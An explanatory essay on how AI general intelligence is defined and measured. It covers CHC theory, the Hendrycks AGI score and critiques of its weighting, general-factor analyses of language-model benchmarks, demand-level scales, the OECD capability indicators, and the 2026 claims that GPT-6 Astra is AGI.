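Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span, which is how many digits someone can repeat back. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top layer is a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

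The best-known broad abilities are fluid and crystallised intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes fluid intelligence as reasoning in new situations with little help from acquired knowledge, and crystallised intelligence as the knowledge and skills people gain from learning and experience. On average, fluid intelligence peaks and declines earlier in life, so a 70-year-old may know far more words than a 20-year-old but take longer to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

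CHC sorts abilities, rather than people, into groups. Psychologists formed the groups by giving people many tests and noticing which scores tended to rise and fall together, so the taxonomy comes from performance data even though it doesn't specify a level of performance. The data came from humans, and AI abilities needn't cluster in the same way. Researchers can also choose how finely to divide the abilities. For example, Jolakoski and colleagues reduce Hendrycks's ten abilities to two, fluid and crystallised, because two are enough for their mathematical model.

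### From ten abilities to one score

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities a weight of 10%. These are the points they awarded to two OpenAI models, both now old:

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
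| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
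| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. Within reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, and "adaptation" (working out an unstated rule from feedback) is worth one.

The framework describes tasks but doesn't specify a dataset. Graders can use the best tests available at the time and judge for themselves whether a system has mastered a task, so two graders may reach different totals. The definition therefore doesn't depend on a particular benchmark, but its criterion is still performance. A full score is harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many people with degrees would presumably fall short.

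The largest gap was in storing new memories, where both models scored zero. In a typical test, a system has to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, and it earned speed points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can reread a huge prompt, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. They want to test the underlying abilities rather than these workarounds. But suppose an agent keeps good notes and passes every memory test a week later. If passing the tests is enough, the agent has the ability. Disqualifying it for using notes would make the criterion depend on mechanism as well as performance.

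The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that nobody has directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) estimate a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, has since said that newer models strengthened this view. A system could score 95% with half marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else.

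### How much the weights matter

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights penalise failures equally even when some are more serious. A system loses ten points if it cannot retain any new information and the same number if it is extremely slow, but a slow system can still learn. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

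We can check how much this choice affects a model's score by letting each weight vary between 5% and 15%. The most favourable weighting gives 15% to each of the model's five best abilities and 5% to each of the others, and the least favourable does the opposite.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% |
| Most favourable | 38.5% | 70.5% |
| Least favourable | 15.5% | 43.5% |

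Different weights, none of them extreme, can therefore put GPT-5 well over halfway to AGI or less than halfway. No set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on every ability. The definition of AGI doesn't depend on the weights either, since a system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% whatever they are.

The overall score also depends on how the ability scores are averaged. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for the absence of another, and recalculates the scores using other kinds of average. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single very low score drags down the result. Fourati starts from a slightly higher figure for GPT-5, 58%, and gets a geometric mean of 16%. Averaging the results across a range of methods,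 from lenient to strict, gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati is right that an average can hide a crippling weakness, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. But the stricter scores are fragile. The geometric mean of any profile containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth of full marks and gets 16%. On the scores in the table above, that replacement gives about 15%, while using 1% of full marks instead would give about 39%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from zero to 30% would add only three points to its ordinary average, bringing it to 60%, but would raise its geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

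Fourati also observes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the 24% is an average of abilities while the ARC-AGI-2 results are shares of puzzles solved, and there is no reason for the two scales to match.

The list of abilities is easier to defend than the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with taking its ten domains from an existing theory, so nobody can drop memory storage because a favourite model fails at it without announcing a revision. The weights were chosen later, specifically for AI, and the century of research on people is not evidence for them.

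### The general factor in people

If a single general ability lies behind all the others, as in the top layer of CHC, researchers might be able to estimate it from the data instead of deciding how much each test should count.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

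To find the general factor, suppose 500 people take ten tests. A researcher rescales the results so that every test has the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation for each of the 45 pairs of tests. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables that would explain these correlations. A simpler relative, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, that total weights all the tests equally and captures this share of the variation:

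Share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45 between each pair, the first principal component explains 50.5% of the variance in scores, in the middle of the 40 to 60% range that researchers usually find in people. The share stays above zero even when the tests are unrelated, and with five unrelated tests it is 20%.

A large share means that one number summarises much of how people differ, but it doesn't explain why. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a supposed single capacity that causes it. Some psychologists think the cause is fast or efficient processing in the brain. Others think each test draws on many small processes, some of which any two tests share. The mutualism model proposes that abilities help one another develop. All these explanations predict positive correlations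 between tests, so finding such correlations can't show which explanation is right.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, thought it was a mistake to call *g* a psychological process because it appears only in differences between people. Correlations can't be calculated from one person's scores on a single occasion, but repeated testing partly solves this problem. Gignac and Szodorai describe an experiment in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. Small changes in a person's scores on different tests tended to go together, especially for working memory and memory of events, though less strongly than scores do across people. This makes a shared cause within each person more plausible, but nine tests of three abilities cover too few mental abilities to establish one.

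The general factor also contains no information about level, because the correlations it is derived from would stay the same if everyone gained 20 points on every test. It therefore differs from the AGI score, which compares a system's level with a human standard.

### The general factor in AI

Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 39 language models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores. All 28 correlations between the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first component captured 90% of the variation in scores, far more than it does in people.

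Much of that could be due to progress over time, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged four to fourteen for a similar reason: both increase with age. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. So a model that scored well for its date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

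The title's "rise and fall" refers to how the first component's share changed when Krakauer analysed each period separately:

| Period | Share on five benchmarks (models) | Share on four benchmarks (models) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | – | 79% (3) |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7) | 92% (8) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7) | 80% (7) |
| September 2024 to 2025 | – | 64% (4) |

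Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, which improved all abilities together, and later specialised in areas such as coding and long chains of reasoning.

This may be true, but the evidence for the fall is thin. The last figure comes from four models. Krakauer shuffled scores among models 10,000 times to see how large a factor chance could produce. In every group large enough to test, the general factor passed and a second factor did not. The fall from 92% to 77% compares two groups of seven models, and saturation could have caused part of it. When every leading model gets nearly all the grade-school arithmetic right, the remaining differences are mostly uncorrelated noise.

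Another of Krakauer's findings is largely a product of arithmetic. After subtracting the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, and took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so subtracting it leaves little more than how far each result lies above or below the model's own average. Those differences must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this forces the correlations to average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer reports. The more informative result is that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science after the subtraction, as did programming with simple arithmetic.

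Krakauer calls a rotation of the factor the most consequential result. Adding the model DeepSeek V3 to the sample turned the weights in the first component by 6.4 degrees. This is a small change, since the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Through 2025, one number could describe most of the variation between language models on these benchmarks. This doesn't establish that the models share a single kind of intelligence, because the correlations could also come from their shared architecture, the overlap in their training text, or developers' efforts to raise these particular scores. The factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero for memory storage, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with any others. A population of models could therefore have a near-perfect general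 factor even if none of them could store memories.

Gignac and Szodorai want AGI to mean something like *g*, the shared variance in artificial systems' scores across different tests, rather than human-level ability. This would make computer science consistent with psychology, but a correlation across systems can't show whether a particular system is AGI, which is what most people who use the term want to know.

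### Intelligence and achievement

Gignac and Szodorai make a more useful distinction between intelligence and achievement. They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal through computational algorithms. They define human intelligence the same way, except that people use perceptual and cognitive processes. Achievement is what someone can do in a particular area after instruction or practice, and expertise is exceptionally high achievement.

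Practice can raise a person's score on a memory test far more than it improves their memory in general. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. After roughly 250 hours of practice, two college students could manage 68 and 82, and with more practice one of them reached 106. Such gains hardly spread to other material, so the scores alone would give a misleading picture of the students' memories. In another study, people who had trained on digits got no better at remembering letters.

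An AI system that trained on the content of a test is in the same position as those students. Its score may be real and useful, but it is evidence of achievement. Even if the system hasn't seen the exact questions, which is the usual worry about contamination, practice on the same type of question is enough to spoil a test of intelligence. Ideally, the test-taker wouldn't even know what type to expect. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence. Ilić and Gignac separately analyzed 591 language models and found a general factor that captured about 66% of the variation. They also interpreted this factor as achievement.

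That verdict needs updating, since AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so they can't have learned the proofs from training data. But novelty comes in degrees, and a new proof may still rely on familiar techniques.

The distinction isn't entirely clear even for people. Gignac and Szodorai count vocabulary as a valid part of an intelligence test, even though people have to learn it. The deciding factor seems to be whether someone studied for the test. People pick up words by reading and talking, so a short list is a fair sample of what they have learned, but it is a poor test of a model that has trained on several dictionaries. Three of Hendrycks's ten abilities (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) depend heavily on learned material, and GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points on those three.

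As with Chollet's measure, whether a success counts as intelligence therefore depends on the system's past, so an evaluator would have to look at the training data as well as the score. But the definition still depends on performance, since the system has to succeed at the new task.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of ranking intelligences on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weigh the vast number of possible goals and environments. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, someone can always build another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different score.

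They also object to using people as the standard, because it keeps changing and favours what our species happens to be good at. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would replace the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by similar mechanisms. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image classifier may completely mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. Critics take such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that it may be responding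 consistently to real patterns that we can't see, and that we still consider people intelligent even though they fall for optical illusions. On their view, neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, can show whether a system has general intelligence.

Minds can be classified by familiarity, or how closely they resemble people, without rewarding success. A machine that shared our memory lapses would be more familiar than one that never forgot anything, and inward familiarity does not depend on performance at all. But familiarity is not a measure of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel still judge by success at goals.

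People who use a single score can reasonably reply that an index doesn't have to measure one underlying thing. A consumer price index combines rent, bread and train fares, and it is useful as long as people know what is in it. AI already has such indexes. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes one, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines nine evaluations, including tests of banking tasks and graduate-level science.

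The choice of weights also matters less when the parts of an index are strongly correlated. Suppose every pair of five benchmarks correlates at 0.71, the average Krakauer found after removing the effect of time. If one index gives triple weight to the first two benchmarks and a rival gives triple weight to the last two, the indexes still correlate at 0.96, so they rank most models in nearly the same order. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the correlation would be only 0.62. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a rival index is always possible, but among similar language models it will often give much the same ranking.

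They acknowledge that a single scale loses less information when abilities correlate strongly, and the reply works only in that case. Krakauer's correlations come from language models that companies built in similar ways. If the sample also included a chess engine, or a person who reads slowly but remembers last week, the correlations would start to weaken and the choice of weights would matter more. A single score is therefore most reliable for comparing language models with each other, but the definition of AGI requires comparing them with people.

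## Scales built from what tasks demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate test questions by how much of each ability they demand, then place an AI system on the same scales according to which questions it gets right. Climbers use the same idea when they grade routes and describe a person's ability by the hardest grade that person can usually manage, so the result doesn't depend on who else was climbing that day.

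### Rating the questions

Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, both of which make a question harder without demanding more of any ability. For example, a question made up of ten simple sums gives a system ten chances to make a mistake but demands no more quantitative reasoning than a single sum.

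Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand), and a written guide describes every level with three examples. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 on the scale for understanding other minds and level 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning.

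OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on all 18 scales. It also rated how hard each answer was to guess. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models, all of which are now old. The strongest was OpenAI's o1.

The ratings can reveal a benchmark's poor construct validity before any system takes the test. The researchers, who now call themselves the ADeLe Team (short for "annotated demand levels"), compared two lists for each of 14 benchmarks: the abilities it claims to measure and the abilities it does measure. SciBench, a set of science problems, did best, but its lists included five abilities in total and only two were on both. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists had nothing in common.

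### From success rates to an ability

Suppose a system takes a set of questions on logical reasoning, with these invented results:

| Level of demand | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 33% | −0.7 |
| 5 | 13% | −1.9 |

At each level, the evaluator uses only questions that demand no more of any other ability than they do of logical reasoning. Otherwise the system might fail a reasoning question because it didn't know some chemistry. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. They fall by about 1.2 per level and reach zero at about 3.4, which gives this curve, where d is the level of demand:

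P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.2 × (d − 3.4)))

The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so here it is 3.4. Zhou and colleagues used this method to measure the ability of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, in natural science and got 4.3.

If a test has equal numbers of questions at each level, the system in the table scores 57%. If half the questions are at level 5 and the rest are spread evenly over the other levels, it scores 41%. Its success rate at each level is the same on both tests, so its ability score is still 3.4. Adding other systems to the comparison doesn't change its ability score either, whereas a general factor depends on which systems are in the sample.

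Two systems with an ability of 3.4 can differ in how reliable they are on easy questions. A second system with a flatter curve, whose log-odds fall by 0.5 per level, could also cross 50% at 3.4 but get only 77% of level 1 questions right. For their final figures, Zhou and colleagues use the area under the curve, which is normally almost the same as the 50% point and can't be negative. The area is 3.4 for the first system but 3.7 for the second, even though the second is less reliable on easy questions.

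Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, because someone can always add a level 6, but the set of questions can. If a newer model answered everything at levels 1 to 5 correctly, the results would fit almost any ability above 5. The method assumes that success falls to zero by an imaginary level 20, so the model's ability could still be anywhere from about 6 to 19. The researchers acknowledge that they have very few good questions at level 5 and above, and propose a second guide to divide them into levels 5 to 10.

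They also call these ratio scales, in Stevens's sense, and say that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success, but their own curves don't behave this way. In the example, going from level 2 to level 4 takes the log-odds from 1.7 to −0.7, whereas halving would give 0.85. If doubling the demand halved the log-odds, a system that succeeded more often than not on easy questions would never drop below 50% on hard ones, and the method couldn't measure its ability. The curves assume that each step up a scale has the same effect on the log-odds, which makes it an interval scale at most.

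### Predicting success on new tasks

To test whether the ratings are useful, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which questions each model would get right. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on the ratings of some questions and the model's results on them, then used it to predict the results on other questions. They compared it with a classifier that used the words in the question and with a language model trained to make the same predictions.

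The figures below are the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. They are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on more accurate models. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Words in the question | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
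| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings have no real advantage over the alternatives on familiar tasks, but they outperform them on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about the questions, but less direct evidence for the ability profiles, because the classifier learns from a model's individual results, not its 18 ability scores.

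*Scales++ (2025)* uses the ratings to choose small sets of questions that make evaluation cheaper. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* extends the method to propensities, which are tendencies such as taking risks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement (2026)* supplies guides for 28 of them, on scales from −3 to +3. Each question has a lower and an upper limit, since too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. A medical question, for example, might require some caution, but not so much that the system refuses to answer.

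### What a level depends on

The guides define the levels without using any AI system's score, so they can classify questions without measuring AI performance. Classes of systems are still defined by performance, because a system belongs to the class "ability of at least 4 in logical reasoning" only if it answers enough hard questions correctly. This criterion doesn't depend on a particular benchmark, since any set of accurately rated questions will do.

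Human performance also affects the spacing of the levels. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues aim for about one person in 10^(l−1) to be able to answer a question at level l, so almost everyone should manage level 1 and about one person in 1,000 should manage level 4. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that using human performance this way isn't circular. They compare it to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length and then using it to measure tables.

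Romero and colleagues checked the spacing between levels against results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large health study. Under the rule of thumb, going up two levels would divide the share of people who succeed by 100. They estimate that it divides the share by about 1,000 on the task-length scale and about 26 on the knowledge scales, and hardly changes it on the comprehension scale. A 4 in comprehension and a 4 in knowledge therefore aren't equally rare among people, so a chart of all 18 abilities can mislead anyone who compares one ability with another.

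These corrections are themselves uncertain. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how one would perform. They checked this approach by having the models estimate a whole sample's results from a subgroup's results. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a reasoning test, but 12 to 16 points on an international school test.

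### Levels that experts assign

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, released a simpler set of scales on 3 June 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators, developed by more than 50 experts over five years, cover nine domains with five levels each. The experts placed the AI systems of the time as follows:

| Domain | Level | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | The most advanced language models |
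| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o, Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs (language models had features of levels 1 and 3) |
| Creativity | Up to 3 | Recent large models, AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | Up to 3 | A sample of 120 applications |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
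| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

The experts in each domain used different evidence. The vision experts combined their sample with a literature review, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's own judgements. The robotic intelligence experts used published work, workshops and interviews. For knowledge, learning and memory, the experts analysed how systems were designed, a rare case of placing AI on an intelligence scale by inspection instead of testing. This works because the levels partly describe mechanisms. Level 1 systems, for instance, keep facts in tables and rules, while level 3 systems learn from huge datasets but not in real time.

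Of the nine scales, only the metacognition scale describes tasks instead of systems. Its experts, who included José Hernández-Orallo of the ADeLe Team, rated the demands of benchmark questions and compared these ratings with language models' results. The ADeLe Team's objection that experts assigned the levels without experimental results is therefore too sweeping.

The metacognition scale has the strangest examples. At level 1, a robot has to cook a cold soup for lactose-intolerant guests. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar and email it to Jason. The email task would be easier for most people, and for a late-2026 agent with access to the computer. The soup can be level 1 because the scale ignores the physical difficulty of cooking, but it is hard to see why the email needs the highest level of metacognition.

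Other scales combine several criteria in one level. ChatGPT 4o is at level 2 for social interaction partly because it has no body and no sense of identity. A later model could be much better at working out what people want and still be at level 2.

The language models that the experts named date from 2022 to 2024, and later systems have overtaken some of the placements:

- **Problem solving.** The experts thought language models were brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. AI has since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians.
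- **Metacognition.** The experts put agents below level 3, where the example is a robot that has to work out how to use an unfamiliar door handle. Leading models now do something very similar when they work out the controls of an ARC-AGI-3 game.
- **Creativity.** The new proofs contradict the experts' view that language models seem unable to advance human thought. They don't settle the level, because level 5 also requires a system to have its own goals.
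- **Knowledge, learning and memory.** Level 4 requires a system to learn through interaction with the world. An agent that keeps notes does this to some extent, if the notes count as part of the system.

The robotics placement was already debatable in 2025, when Waymo's cars were carrying passengers without a driver. The OECD lists high-performance autonomous driving among the typical tasks of level 5, but that level also requires a robot to do several complex tasks, and Waymo's cars only drive.

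### Hard for people, hard for machines?

Demand ratings may be a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for AI if they mainly reflect what people find hard. Similarly, climbing grades would be a poor guide to what a gecko finds difficult, because it can run up a smooth wall that no climber could manage.

The ratings depend on GPT-4o's judgement as well as the guides. Five of the researchers checked 900 of its ratings. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus they reached afterwards averaged 0.86. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict from the ratings, which might mean that the ratings partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o. But Llama 3.1 405B's results were nearly as predictable, so this probably isn't the main reason the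 ratings predict results.

Without such a guide, language models are poor at judging how hard a question is for people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions that students had already answered. The average correlation between the ratings and the real difficulty was only 0.28. The models' own mistakes predicted what students found hard even less well, and many questions that students found difficult were trivial for the models.

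Studies of puzzles and children's tests find some overlap between human and machine difficulty:

- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models (2025)* compares models with people who solved the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. The correlations between human difficulty and the models' misses were between 0.28 and 0.42.
- *The Shared Word (2026)* finds that models generally do better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solve. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong.
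- *LEVANTE-bench (2026)* finds that children and models broadly agree on which of six kinds of task are hard, but agree much less about questions of the same kind. People were relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

Romero and colleagues reply that human and AI errors are correlated if researchers find a good measure of difficulty, and they cite results on addition and anagrams. The demand ratings successfully predicted language models' results, which supports this claim. But the classifiers learned separately for each model how it responds to each demand, so they could predict well even if a demand that is hard for people made little difference to a particular model.

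An evaluator can check whether a scale measures a system's ability by seeing whether the system's success falls as the rated demand rises. On most of the 18 scales, success did fall for the language models of 2025. It wouldn't for a pocket calculator tested on multiplication. For the calculator, 7,418 × 8,263 is no harder than 7 × 8, so its curve would be flat and would give no meaningful level of ability.

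## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The two best-known announcements that AGI has arrived used no scale, test or definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made them in the first week of September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Most of the researchers who argued about the claim afterwards had a definition in mind, but their definitions differed.

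### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman ended a press briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). During the briefing, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

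Brockman had been just as vague in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about how people will use the term, so it would have to be tested with something like an opinion poll rather than a benchmark.

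OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But he also told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things that matter, and Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him calling this "a very AGI-like thing".

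Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. He credited Astra and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train it, Roytburg reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In the same post he promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI was here. That time he gave a working definition, which R&D World calls modest: an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. If AGI by that definition already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra six months later. TechSpot reports that Huang described the AGI milestone as senseless on an earnings call for the quarter ending in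 August.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang's September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Without a definition, the claim can't be checked. This is a bigger problem than Brockman and Huang's commercial interest in the claim, which doesn't make them wrong. People with less at stake had said similar things. For example, according to Semafor, the physicist who invented the term AGI had said by the time ARC-AGI-3 came out in March that AGI was already here.

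### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, tried to check the claim anyway. In a report on 10 September, it noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI either. It therefore compared Astra's public results with a long list of tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed. These are some of them:

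| Test | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Converse like a person |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for from its design |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve any problem that examiners can build from the objects in a room |
| Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Robot Student Test | Take university classes alongside people and earn a degree |
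| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks |

The list also includes the anytime test, ARC-AGI, Google DeepMind's levels, and benchmarks for Atari games, robots, scientific discovery and driving.

For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. It's reasonable to infer that Astra converses at least as well as those models, but that isn't a test result. The Lovelace Test may also be too easy for modern AI. Engineers can't fully explain how a large neural network produces anything it writes, so even a dull paragraph arguably passes. Astra can't attempt the Coffee Test without a robot.

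Most of the direct evidence on Astra comes from benchmarks. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. OpenAI's own figures include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks has a pass mark for AGI, so neither the high scores nor the low ones count as passing or failing a test of general intelligence.

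The society also warns against giving Astra credit for another model's work. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when the society published its report. If it holds up, it is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but Astra should be credited only with formalising and checking it. If separate systems' abilities could be counted together, a company could claim AGI by owning a few hundred specialised programs, such as a chess engine and a translator. Astra and the internal model might count as one system if OpenAI let Astra call on the internal model whenever it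 got stuck, but Brockman and Huang were praising Astra by itself.

### General from the start

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together. He complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or want to know whether a machine is conscious.

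A chess engine and a language model both train on one task, but Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Some patients who lose their language after brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics, but he says that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models, so the range of things a user can ask for becomes open-ended.

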